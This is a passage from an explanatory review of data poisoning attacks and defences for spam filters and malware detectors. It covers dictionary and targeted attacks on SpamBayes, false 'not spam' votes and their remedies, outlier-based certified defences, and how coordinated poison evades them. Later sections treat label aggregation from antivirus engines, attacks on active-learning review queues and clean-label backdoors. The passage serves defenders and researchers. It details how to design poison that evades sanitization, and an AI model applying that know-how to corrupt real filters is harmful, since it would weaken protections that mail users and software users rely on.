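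| A colleague's surname | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The word "meeting" is still a sign of legitimate mail because so many legitimate messages contain it. But the colleague's surname, which used to be excellent evidence that a message was legitimate, is now strong evidence of spam.

In SpamBayes, one word's score doesn't affect another's, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message, so adding more words never weakens the attack. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and, separately, the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When the attack messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of about 10,000, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

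One per cent understates the attacker's influence because the attack messages were very long. At 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. The contamination fraction was therefore 0.02 by message count but about 0.86 by word count. A limit on message length would make this attack harder, though an attacker could respond with more and shorter messages.

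An attacker who wants to block one particular message, such as a rival contractor's bid, needs far fewer words. In Nelson and colleagues' test of this attack, the attacker added 300 messages to a training set of 5,000. Guessing 30 per cent of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60 per cent of cases.

The attack raises the scores of spam as well as honest mail, so Nelson and colleagues tried choosing new thresholds from the scores of a held-back half of the training mail. SpamBayes then never classified honest mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the training mail.

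### Attempts on real mail providers

The best-documented attacks on real providers use false labels to try to get spam delivered. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of user reports from a large web mail provider. Spammers had taken over ordinary people's accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the provider would take longer to block the computers sending it. The study's detection method found 1.1 million accounts that had probably been compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent.

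Google has seen the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how much spam got through as a result.

False votes on whether mail is spam have more effect when few honest users vote. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's filtering, that training relied heavily on users' reports, though many users rarely or never made any. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies may enter the training set labeled as legitimate mail, even without an attack.

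Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute. He also advises running each new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and testing it on a curated set of attacks and normal content before launch. This test can keep a damaged classifier out of use, but it doesn't identify the messages that damaged it.

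### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing how each training message affects the filter, a defence they call Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Their small first trial used 20 training messages and 50 test messages at a time. Adding one dictionary message made SpamBayes misclassify at least 6.8 more honest messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message increased the number by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those numbers would have caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

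Several of the same researchers ran a larger test in 2010, with this procedure:

1. Take a pool of about 1,000 messages and set aside 25 honest and 25 spam messages for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw three pairs of samples, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for testing.
3. Train a filter on each training sample and count its correct answers on the matching test sample.
4. Add the candidate message to each training sample, retrain, and count again.
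5. Average the changes over the three pairs, separately for honest mail and spam.
6. Do the same for the calibration messages. Reject the candidate if either of its changes is more than three standard deviations below the calibration messages' median.

They then let attack messages make up 1 per cent of the training mail:

| What the attack messages contain | Honest mail classified as honest, no defence | With RONI |
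|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| The Usenet list | 47% | 95% |
| The English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Half the words of one target message | 5.8% (target only) | 19% (target only) |
| All the words of one target message | 0% (target only) | 21% (target only) |

RONI rejected every dictionary attack message. It did badly against targeted attacks because a message aimed at one future bid may not change how the filter classifies any of the 100 test messages. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages. A defender could include messages similar to the target in the test sample, but only if they knew which message the attacker wanted to block.

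Even without an attack, RONI discarded about 3 per cent of the mail. The share classified correctly fell from 97 to 95 per cent for legitimate mail but rose from 80 to 87 per cent for spam, so some of the rejected messages may have been doing more harm than good. A bigger drawback was that RONI retrained several filters for every candidate message, which made training roughly a hundred times slower. The researchers also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter needs, because they differ from earlier spam.

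RONI also needs a trusted pool of mail, because one more attack message does little additional damage if the pool already contains some. Suppose a training sample has 50 honest and 50 spam messages, and a certain surname occurs in one honest message and no spam. The first attack message that contains the surname raises the surname's spam score from 0 to 0.50, the second to 0.66 and the third to 0.74. If the sample already contains two attack messages, the third may look harmless. With 1 per cent of the pool poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain one attack message on average.

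### Correcting labels by looking at the neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, propose a defence against false labels, like the "not spam" votes, that needs less computation. For each training example, the defender finds the k most similar examples. If the most common label among them makes up at least a fraction η of their labels, the defender gives the example that label. The threshold η is between 0.5 and 1, and a higher value means fewer labels change.

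They tested it on breast cancer records, handwritten digits and the Spambase emails, with 100 training examples at a time. An attacker who flipped the most damaging 20 per cent of labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. With the defence, error rates were about the same as without an attack for the medical records and the emails, and slightly higher for the digits. The defence slightly increased errors when there was no attack.

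They set η to 0.5 in these tests. With only two classes, the most common label among an example's neighbours always has a share of at least one half, so the defence gave every example that label, whatever its own had been. This works when false labels are scattered among correct ones. But if a spammer sends 100 nearly identical messages and uses stolen accounts to label 70 of them "not spam", the other 30 are surrounded mostly by false labels, and the defence will probably relabel them "not spam" too.

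Paudice and colleagues leave attackers who coordinate in this way to future work. They used a trusted set of 100 examples to choose k. The method changes only labels, so it has nothing to correct when an attacker sends spam that people correctly label as spam.

### A limit on the damage after removing outliers

A defender can also remove training examples that look unlike the rest, without testing their effect on accuracy. The rationale is that an example that closely resembles clean data should do little harm. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) examines how much damage an attacker can still do with examples that pass this filter.

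They studied two outlier tests that start from the centre of each class, which is the average of its examples' features. The *sphere* test removes every example that is too far from the centre of its class. The *slab* test measures distance only along the line between the two centres, since differences in that direction matter most for telling the classes apart.

Let F be the set of examples that pass the test, and let the attacker add ε poisoned examples for every clean one. For any choice of classifier parameters θ, calculate

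U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε · (greatest loss on any example in F)

The lowest value of U(θ) is approximately an upper bound on the classifier's average loss on new data, whatever the attacker adds. The argument has four steps:

1. If the training set is large enough, the loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned examples can only increase the total.
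3. The attacker tries to make this total as large as possible, knowing that the defender will then choose the θ that makes it as small as possible. Letting the attacker choose after seeing θ can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper bound.
4. Once θ is fixed, the attacker's best move is to put every poisoned example at the point in F with the greatest loss, which gives U(θ).

Steinhardt and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. This loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so an upper limit on the average loss is also an upper limit on the error rate.

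In a simple example, a filter has one feature, x, and gives each message the score θx. All the clean spam has x = 2, and all the clean honest mail has x = −2. The attacker adds 3 poisoned messages for every 100 clean ones. The outlier test removes any message more than r from the centre of its class.

| Distance allowed, r | Worst message labelled spam that passes | Best θ | Limit on average loss |
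|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | x = −3 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 100 | x = −98 | 0 | 1.03 |

With r = 5, the worst poisoned message has a loss of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and 3 per cent of that is 0.075. With r = 100, the limit is above 1, so it is useless.

Honest messages can be 100 from their own centre even when the two centres are only 4 apart, because distance grows with the square root of the number of features. This is the typical distance, for example, if messages have 10,000 irrelevant features that each vary with a standard deviation of 1. A sphere test that keeps ordinary mail must then also let the attacker place messages 100 away along the line between the centres. The slab test limits distance only along that line, so Steinhardt and colleagues used the two tests together.

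The calculation also produces an attack. The defender's program repeatedly finds the worst permitted example for the current classifier and adjusts the classifier to it. The collected examples show how much damage is actually possible. If that damage is close to the upper limit, the limit overstates the possible damage only slightly.

### Known and estimated centres

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the defender knew the true class centres. They tried to poison two image collections, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. Even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, none of their attacks raised the error rate above 4 per cent. They calculated upper limits of 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the animals. But on IMDB film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, just 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error rate from 12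 to 23 per cent.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from the data, and the poisoned examples shift the estimates. Suppose the filter above has 1,000 clean spam messages and 1,000 honest ones, and the defender allows a distance of 5 from the estimated centre. If the attacker adds 60 messages labelled as spam, or 3 per 100 clean ones, those messages can have x = −3.3 and still pass. That is only slightly beyond the −3 allowed with a known centre. If the attacker adds 600, they can have x = −6, because they shift the estimated spam centre from 2 to −1 and messages that would have been obvious outliers now pass.

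The results on the digits fit this pattern. With up to 5 poisoned examples per 100, Steinhardt and colleagues could guarantee a low error rate. With 30 per 100, an attack that moved the centres raised the error rate to 40 per cent, far above the 7 per cent limit that applies when the defender knows the true centres. A defender with a few verified examples could estimate the centres from those instead.

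The limit is approximate even with known centres, because it assumes that the outlier test barely changes the clean data. That is doubtful if the test removes 30 per cent of the data, one of the settings mentioned in the paper. The defender also needs a clean data set to calculate the limit, so it is more useful for testing a defence during development than for checking a training set that may already be poisoned. The limit covers only the average error, so a filter with an error rate of 7 per cent could still block every message from one company. Certificates based on voting among separately trained models cover individual predictions instead.

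### Poison that passes five outlier tests

The film reviews suggested that text is especially vulnerable. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then tried a wider range of outlier tests on a linear support vector machine. Besides the sphere and slab tests, they removed examples that

- a classifier trained on all the data fitted badly,
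- did not match the main patterns of variation in the data, or
- were far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues designed attacks that got past these tests, unlike the earlier attacks they tried. With 3 per cent poisoned data, their attacks raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron email and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews.

The poisoned examples passed because the attacker planned them as a group. A strange message is easy to spot alone, but several similar ones give each other close neighbours, so each looks normal to a nearest-neighbour test. Tests based on class centres are harder to fool this way, since a few examples hardly move a centre. Against these tests, the attacker looks for the most damaging examples within the permitted distance of the centre. Ordinary outlier tests suit accidental errors, which occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate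 the errors.

Koh and colleagues also found problems with two other remedies. Removing the examples that the trained classifier fits worst can fail, because an attacker can choose examples that the poisoned classifier fits well. Penalising complicated rules more heavily should limit any one example's influence, but it can make the attack more effective, because the classifier is then less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its answers elsewhere.

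These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the training method and the test messages. Koh and colleagues defend the assumption that attackers know the test messages on the grounds that an attacker who wants particular errors knows which items matter, while the defender may not. The defences were also fully automatic. A person reading the poisoned messages might have noticed that they made no sense, but a large mail provider can't have people read all its training mail.

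Some data sets are easier to poison than others. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the film reviews are vulnerable because their two classes are poorly separated and poisoned examples can have an unusually large effect on the classifier. The handwritten ones and sevens resisted 3 per cent poison so well that the researchers used 10 per cent to compare defences on them. A defence may therefore succeed on those digits largely because they are hard to poison.

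### Measuring how examples pull on the classifier

Statisticians have long studied methods that still work when part of the data is wrong, such as the median in the first section. Researchers have extended this approach, called robust statistics, to machine learning. One such method is SEVER (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019). *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes SEVER as looking for outliers among the examples' gradients. An example's gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, it pulls on the classifier's parameters during training.

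To see why this helps, suppose that the clean examples' pulls cancel out, while a share ε of the data all pulls in one direction with strength g. The average pull is then εg, and the poisoned examples add ε(1 − ε)g² to the variance in that direction. If the defender removes examples until the variance is at most v, the average pull can be no greater than

√[εv / (1 − ε)]

With v = 1, this is about 0.18 when ε is 0.03 and 0.65 when ε is 0.3. The attacker can't hide the harmful examples by grouping them, because their combined pull shows up in the variance even if each has many neighbours. But if the clean examples vary a lot, the defender has to allow a large v. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind such guarantees often fail in practice when attackers also try to avoid detection.

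TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues proposed for regression in 2018, is simpler. It repeatedly searches for the subset of the training data that a model can fit with the lowest loss, and trains only on that subset.

Most of these defences assume that the defender knows ε, the fraction of the training data that is contaminated. If the true fraction is 3 per cent and the defender removes 20 per cent of the training set, the discarded data includes clean examples amounting to at least 17 per cent of the set. If the defender removes too little, poison remains. A defender who can't check the labels has no obvious way to find ε.

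Knowing ε exactly may not help either. Suppose 70 honest readings are spread evenly between −10 and 10, so their mean is 0, and an attacker plants 30 readings at 8. The plain mean of all 100 is 2.4. The defender correctly tells TRIM to keep 70 readings, and it keeps the 70 that lie closest together, which are all 30 planted readings and the 40 highest honest ones. Their mean is 5.9. The median of all 100 readings is about 4.3. Both methods therefore do worse here than the undefended mean, although they would easily have handled planted readings of 1,000,000.

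### A 2026 test and a new defence

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same effect in larger experiments, though with regression rather than classification. They used data on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Their attacker knew the model and the training data but not the defence, and chose poisoned examples by weighing the damage against the risk of detection.

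They tested SEVER, TRIM and Huber loss. Huber loss is an older method that limits the influence of distant points by counting large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. When the attacker cared mostly about avoiding detection, most defences made predictions worse than no defence would have. When the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped, but often only while poisoned examples made up less than about 15 per cent of the training set. The attacks designed to avoid detection did less damage to an undefended model, so adding one of these defences may increase damage that would otherwise have been modest.

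Their alternative, BayesClean, does not need to know ε or have a trusted set. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, where

σ² = (estimated noise in the data) + (uncertainty about the model)

The defense keeps examples within c₁σ of the predicted value, where σ is the estimated noise, marks those between c₁σ and c₂σ for inspection, and rejects those further away. In the experiments, it rejected the marked examples too. If the poison is inconsistent with the clean data, σ increases and the band widens, so the number of rejected examples depends on the data and not on a guess about ε. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used the same c₁ and c₂ for every data set.

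BayesClean did about as well as the other defences when there was little poison, and better than most when poisoned examples made up more than roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the training set. Such large shares are plausible for sensor networks, where one flaw may let an attacker take over many identical devices, but less plausible for a mail provider that limits how much each sender or user contributes. The results also may not carry over to spam filters because a regression attacker can shift a number slightly, while a spam label has only two possible values.

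The researchers used the same attack against every defence and did not design one to defeat BayesClean. An attacker who knew about the band could keep the poison inside it. In the example with 100 readings, the standard deviation is about 6.1, so the planted readings at 8 are less than one standard deviation from the plain mean of 2.4. A band extending one standard deviation either side of that mean would keep all 30 planted readings and remove 28 honest ones, most of them low, which would raise the mean to about 4.7.

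## Malware labels: buying and combining imperfect judgements

Mail providers can train on their users' spam reports, but developers of malware detectors either pay experts for labels or use the verdicts of existing antivirus products. The experiment with simulated malware authors assumed such labels were correct, but in practice they contain many errors.

### Seventy opinions on one file

VirusTotal is an online service that scans a submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines from different companies and returns each engine's verdict. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large collection of Android malware, gives the example of a report in which 34 of 72 engines detected the file. VirusTotal doesn't combine the verdicts into an overall answer, so anyone who wants a label has to decide how many detections are enough to call a file malware.

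Most researchers have guessed at how to turn antivirus engines' verdicts into a single label. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 used a threshold for how many engines must flag a file as malicious, and 50 of those set it at one. Ten papers relied on hand-picked groups of reputable engines, but the groups differed. Only 11 of the 115 allowed for verdicts changing over time.

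To see how much engines' verdicts change, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files first submitted on 31 August 2018. At least one engine had flagged about half of them. The researchers had 65 engines rescan every file daily for 396 days, apart from 18 days lost to technical problems, and counted 2.57 million changes of verdict. More than two thirds of these changes belonged to brief glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and then changed it back at the next scan. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in 15 per cent of cases an engine gave a different verdict even though its version and last update date were the same.

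Only 9 per cent of the files kept the same verdict from every engine all year, but combining the verdicts made the labels much more stable. When one detection was enough to label a file malicious, 42 per cent of files changed label at least once. When two were required, only 3 per cent did, because a glitch in one engine no longer mattered. Very high thresholds were unstable again, with 45 per cent of files changing label at a threshold of 50.

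A stable label can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues made 356 test files that they knew to be either malicious or harmless. They disguised four ransomware programs with two obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code to make it hard to analyse, and checked that the disguised versions still did damage. Software companies use the same tools to protect their code from copying, so the researchers also disguised two harmless programs. After about three months, three quarters of the engines detected nearly all the ransomware disguised with one tool, but only a quarter did so with the other.

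About three quarters of the engines also flagged some of the disguised harmless programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 per cent of them. Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec were among the engines that seemed to treat the disguise itself as evidence that a program was malicious. For ordinary harmless programs, any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well. When the harmless programs were disguised, only a threshold between about 45 and 55 made the label "malicious" right 95 per cent of the time, and it missed around half of the malware. These test files came from very few originals, so the exact percentages may not hold for other software, but the results show why no single threshold suits every collection.

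Newer data sets use stricter labelling rules. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected more than 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file malicious if at least five engines without known business ties to each other detected it, and harmless if no engine detected it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded everything in between. This should make the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the files that are hardest to judge, so a detector may do better on this collection than in use.

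The delay matters because new malware can evade every engine at once. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no engine detected at first but that were later labelled malicious. A detector trained on the first day's verdicts would have learned that they were all harmless.

Scanners sometimes disagree because they look for different things, not because one of them is wrong. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares VirusTotal with two other scanners on 67,453 "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Agreement between any two scanners was barely better than chance (0.045 to 0.082 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). VirusTotal flagged 73 per cent of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while a scanner called SkillSpector flagged 7 per cent. VirusTotal's engines look for malicious code, whereas SkillSpector uses a language model to look for risks in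 what a skill discloses and is allowed to do, so a vote between them would combine judgements about different things.

### Giving better engines more votes

A simple threshold counts every engine equally. If some engines are more accurate than others, a defender can do better with a weighted vote. Suppose engine i is right with probability pᵢ, whether the file is malicious or harmless, and the engines make their errors independently. Let π be the share of files that are malicious before anyone scans them. By Bayes' rule, each "malicious" verdict multiplies the odds that the file is malicious by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and each "harmless" verdict divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

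log odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σ vᵢ · log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

where vᵢ is +1 if engine i says "malicious" and −1 if it says "harmless". If both kinds of error are equally bad, the defender should label the file malicious when the sum is above zero. An engine that is right half the time has a weight of log 1 = 0, so its verdict counts for nothing.

Suppose three engines are right 90, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, and half of all files are malicious. The first engine's weight is log 9 = 2.20. Each of the others has a weight of log(7/3) = 0.85, or 1.69 together, so the first engine decides the vote even when both others disagree with it. When they do, the probability that it is right falls to 62 per cent, still more than half. The weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a simple majority.

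With a third 70 per cent engine, the three weaker engines have a combined weight of 2.54. They can now overrule the first engine when all three agree, and the vote is right 91 per cent of the time.

The sum also depends on the starting odds. If one file in ten is malicious, the sum starts at −2.20, and an alarm from the 90 per cent engine raises it only to zero. The defender therefore needs support from a second engine before applying the label.

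Real engines are also designed to avoid blocking harmless programs, and they miss new malware more often than they raise false alarms. Suppose an engine detects 70 per cent of malware and flags 1 per cent of harmless files. An alarm from it should add log(0.70/0.01) = 4.25, but the absence of an alarm should subtract only log(0.99/0.30) = 1.19, so one engine's alarm outweighs the absence of alarms from three others with the same rates.

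### Engines that copy one another

The weights are correct only if the engines make their errors independently, and many of them don't. Zhu and colleagues found five groups, containing 16 engines in all, whose members gave almost identical verdicts over time. In one group of six, which included BitDefender, ESET-NOD32 and GData, any two engines had nearly the same history of verdicts on 98 per cent of the files. Some of the groups had an obvious explanation, since ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast belong to the same company. But Microsoft's engine closely matched two from McAfee, which is a separate company.

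Zhu and colleagues also measured how often one engine changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. A few engines, such as AegisLab and F-Secure, regularly followed many others. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) takes this kind of evidence to mean that copying labels is widespread in the industry. Timing alone can't prove copying, since two companies may react separately to the same news about a file. Shared errors do the same damage to a weighted vote whether or not anyone copied.

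If two of the three 70 per cent engines in the earlier example copy the third, all three always agree. Their combined weight of 2.54 then always beats the 90 per cent engine's 2.20, and the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time instead of 91. The defender would do better to ignore all three and use the 90 per cent engine alone. With six 70 per cent engines that always agree, their verdict would appear to be 99.4 per cent certain but would be wrong three times in ten.

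Copying also spoils the usual way to estimate an engine's accuracy without checked files, which is to look at how often the engines agree. If two engines err independently and agree on a share a of the files, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three engines there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. In the original example, the first engine agrees with each of the others on 66 per cent of files, and those two agree with each other on 58 per cent. Solving the equations recovers the true accuracies of 90, 70 and 70 per cent. But if the third engine copies the second, those two agree on every file, and the equations give an accuracy of 66 per cent for the best engine and 100 per cent for the other two.

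Zhu and colleagues criticise an earlier method of combining verdicts for assuming that the verdicts are independent. According to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), the method's developers trained it on reports about some 280,000 files, but more files can't correct an error that several engines share. *AndroTruth* (2025) raises the same objection to tools that identify a malware sample's family by combining engines' labels, and takes its own labels only from experts' technical reports.

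Joyce and colleagues' rule of five engines without known ties keeps the most obviously linked engines from being counted as independent. Without it, the group of six could have labelled a file malicious on its own. The rule can't account for undisclosed ties, and an attacker who wants a false label needs to fool only the engine that others follow.

### Eighty expert reviews a day

A defender who doesn't trust the engines can pay an expert to analyse some of the files, using *active learning* to choose which ones. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, is to pick the files that the current classifier labels with the least confidence, since expert labels for those files should improve it the most. After each round of labelling, the defender retrains the classifier and picks again.

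Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, studied how much a daily budget of reviews could improve a detector. They used 1.1 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Each week, their system prepared its training labels in four steps:

1. Label a file malicious if enough engines have already detected it.
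2. Among the remaining files, label those that the current classifier scores above a high cut-off malicious too.
3. Send the files with the highest scores below the cut-off to the reviewers, up to the limit of the budget.
4. Label everything else harmless.

Step 1 relies on the engines rarely raising false alarms. Among files scanned more than once, 30 per cent gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25 per cent lost that many. A detection is therefore good evidence that a file is malicious, but a file without detections may be malware that the engines do not yet recognise.

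Step 3 departs from uncertainty sampling because a review changes a file's label only if the reviewer finds malware. Unreviewed files are labelled "harmless" by default. Eighty reviews would change about 40 labels if each file were 50 per cent likely to be malicious, and about 64 if each were 80 per cent likely.

At a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, the detector caught 72 per cent of malware without any reviews, 77 per cent with ten reviews a day and 89 per cent with 80. On average, the first ten daily reviews added about half a percentage point each, and the next 70 added less than a fifth of a point each. With 80 reviews, the system also caught 42 per cent of the malware that every engine had missed at first. Reviewers who recognised only 90 per cent of malware and mislabelled 5 per cent of harmless files as malware still raised detection to 82 per cent. At a stricter false alarm rate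 of 0.1 per cent, plain uncertainty sampling detected 17 percentage points less than the full system.

Brad Miller and colleagues simulated the expert reviewer instead of using a human one. They used the verdicts that VirusTotal's engines gave at least eight months after a file appeared, and counted the file as malicious if at least four of 32 engines detected it. The simulated expert's labels therefore included any mistakes the engines had not corrected by then. Four of the 32 engines also belong to a group of six that Zhu and colleagues later found to be nearly identical. If those four were already this similar in 2012, their detections could have been enough to label a file malicious while amounting to only one independent judgement.

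The budget is also larger than it sounds, because the collection contained about 1,200 new files a day and 80 reviews covered roughly one in fifteen. An antivirus company that received 300,000 files a day, the figure Brad Miller and colleagues quote, would need 20,000 daily reviews to cover the same share. Miller and colleagues accept that a larger pool may need more reviews but suggest training on only a sample of it.

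They also found a flaw in how researchers usually test malware detectors. When they trained the detector on labels that became available only months later, its measured detection rate rose from 72 to 91 per cent without any reviews. Developers of a working detector have to train it before the engines produce those labels. Anyone who trains a detector on an old collection with mature labels inflates its measured detection rate in the same way.

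### Filling the reviewers' queue

An attacker who can predict which files the defender will select for labelling can use that to influence training. In most poisoning attacks, the attacker can't be sure that anyone will look at the planted examples. But if the defender uses uncertainty sampling, the attacker only has to submit files that the classifier can't classify confidently, and the defender will select them and pay an expert to label them.

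David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed that an earlier attack of this kind could work even when experts labelled the planted examples correctly, although it had seemed to depend on their mistakes. Suppose reviewers check ten ordinary files of one ambiguous kind and find six malicious, so the classifier learns to block that kind. If an attacker then adds 30 harmless programs of the same kind and the reviewers label them all correctly, only 6 of the 40 files are malicious, and the classifier learns to let the whole kind through.

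Their remedy is to choose each file by a criterion picked at random. In a later review, David Miller and colleagues list four criteria a defender may have reasons to use anyway: choosing the file whose label is most uncertain, the one least like any seen before, the one most likely to belong to a category of interest, or one at random.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 new files come from an attacker and lie closer to the classifier's dividing line than any others. With 80 reviews a day and pure uncertainty sampling, all 80 go to the attacker's files. If each of the four criteria selects 20 files instead, uncertainty sampling still selects only the attacker's files, but random sampling selects fewer than one of them on average. The results for the other two criteria depend on what else the attacker has submitted.

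An attacker who knows the mixture of selection criteria can prepare some files for each one except random selection, which picks the attacker's files only in proportion to their number, however they are designed. But random selection wastes effort on harmless files. If one undetected file in 100 is malicious, 20 random reviews a day would find one new piece of malware every five days on average.

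David Miller and colleagues report that mixing defeated the attack without significantly reducing accuracy or the speed of learning. They tested it with a simple linear classifier on artificial data and handwritten digits, so the result may not carry over to malware. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) offers some support from security, though it did not test attacks on the review queue. In that study of intruders who misuse programs already installed on the victim's computer, choosing both uncertain and unusual commands for review worked better than choosing at random or using either criterion alone.

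Brad Miller and colleagues' selection rule has a similar weakness, although they did not test an attack on it. An attacker could use up the day's reviews by submitting harmless files that score just below the cut-off. Real malware could then be labelled "harmless" in step 4. Miller and colleagues suggest grouping similar files to avoid duplicate reviews, which would help if the attacker's files were all alike.

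*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies the problem in theory, assuming an attacker who in effect knows which labels the defender will request. The defender goes through the m examples in order and assumes the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of them. At each point, the defender keeps every classifier that makes at most ηm mistakes on the labels requested so far, and requests a new label only if those classifiers disagree about the example. A few planted labels therefore can't eliminate the right classifier. The method needs a limit on the share of examples the attacker can corrupt, and considering every possible classifier would be impractical for a large detector.

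An attacker can also use the queue to plant a backdoor. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) slightly altered examples to make the classifier's predictions uncertain, so that the defender would select them for labelling. The backdoor worked in up to 94 per cent of attempts, although the attacker controlled only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the data. The people who labelled the examples did not notice the changes.

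### Backdoors in harmless files

More accurate labels don't help against a clean-label backdoor attack. The attacker plants a pattern in harmless programs, which engines and experts correctly label harmless, and later adds the same pattern to malware. Severi, Meyer, Coull and Oprea designed such an attack for malware classifiers in 2021, and *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

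To choose the pattern, the attacker needs to know which features the classifier uses and roughly how much each one matters. Without a defence, the two strongest versions of the attack got an average of 34 per cent of the malware carrying the pattern past the classifier by poisoning 1 per cent of the training data, and almost all of it by poisoning 4 per cent. A stealthier version got 9 and 49 per cent through at the same poisoning rates.

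A defender could retrain the classifier on data known to be clean until it stops responding to the planted pattern. Severi and colleagues tried one such method, Selective Amnesia, on a detector of malicious network traffic. A clean set equal to 1 per cent of the training data was too small to prevent the attack. With 5 per cent, the attack's success rate fell from about 65 to 30 per cent. For a training set of 600,000 files, 5 per cent is 30,000 files, which would take more than a year to review at 80 a day. The reviewers would also have to look for planted patterns, which is harder than deciding whether a program is malicious.

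### Sorting files without a clean set

Severi and colleagues propose a defence that needs no checked files. It relies on two facts about the attack. The poisoned files are all among those labelled harmless, and they share unusual values of features that matter to the classifier. The procedure is:

1. Find the most informative features with a simple decision tree. For malware files, Severi and colleagues kept 16 of about 2,300.
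2. Group the files labelled harmless into clusters with similar values of those features.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a classifier on it together with all the files labelled malicious.
4. Measure the classifier's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the 5 per cent of clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set, and retrain.
5. Repeat step 4 until the clean set contains 80 per cent of the clusters.
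6. Discard the rest, or keep them but replace their most important features with values taken from the clean set, which Severi and colleagues call patching.

A classifier trained on data without the pattern doesn't learn to associate it with harmless programs. Poisoned clusters therefore tend to have a high loss and stay near the bottom of the list, while ordinary harmless programs join the clean set.

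Severi and colleagues also tried a more selective way to choose suspect clusters. They measured how much the classifier's loss on each cluster fell after training on it, and discarded only clusters with an unusually large fall. The table shows how often the two strongest attacks succeeded against a malware classifier.

| Share of training data poisoned | No defence | Discard the last 20% of clusters | Discard by change in loss | Patch the last 20% |
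|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 25.7% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 25.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 68.2% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% | Not reported |

Discarding clusters worked well, though each figure averages only two runs per attack. Patching did little and sometimes made things worse. Against the stealthier attack with 1 per cent poison, patching the clusters chosen by their change in loss raised the attack's success rate from 9 to 36 per cent.

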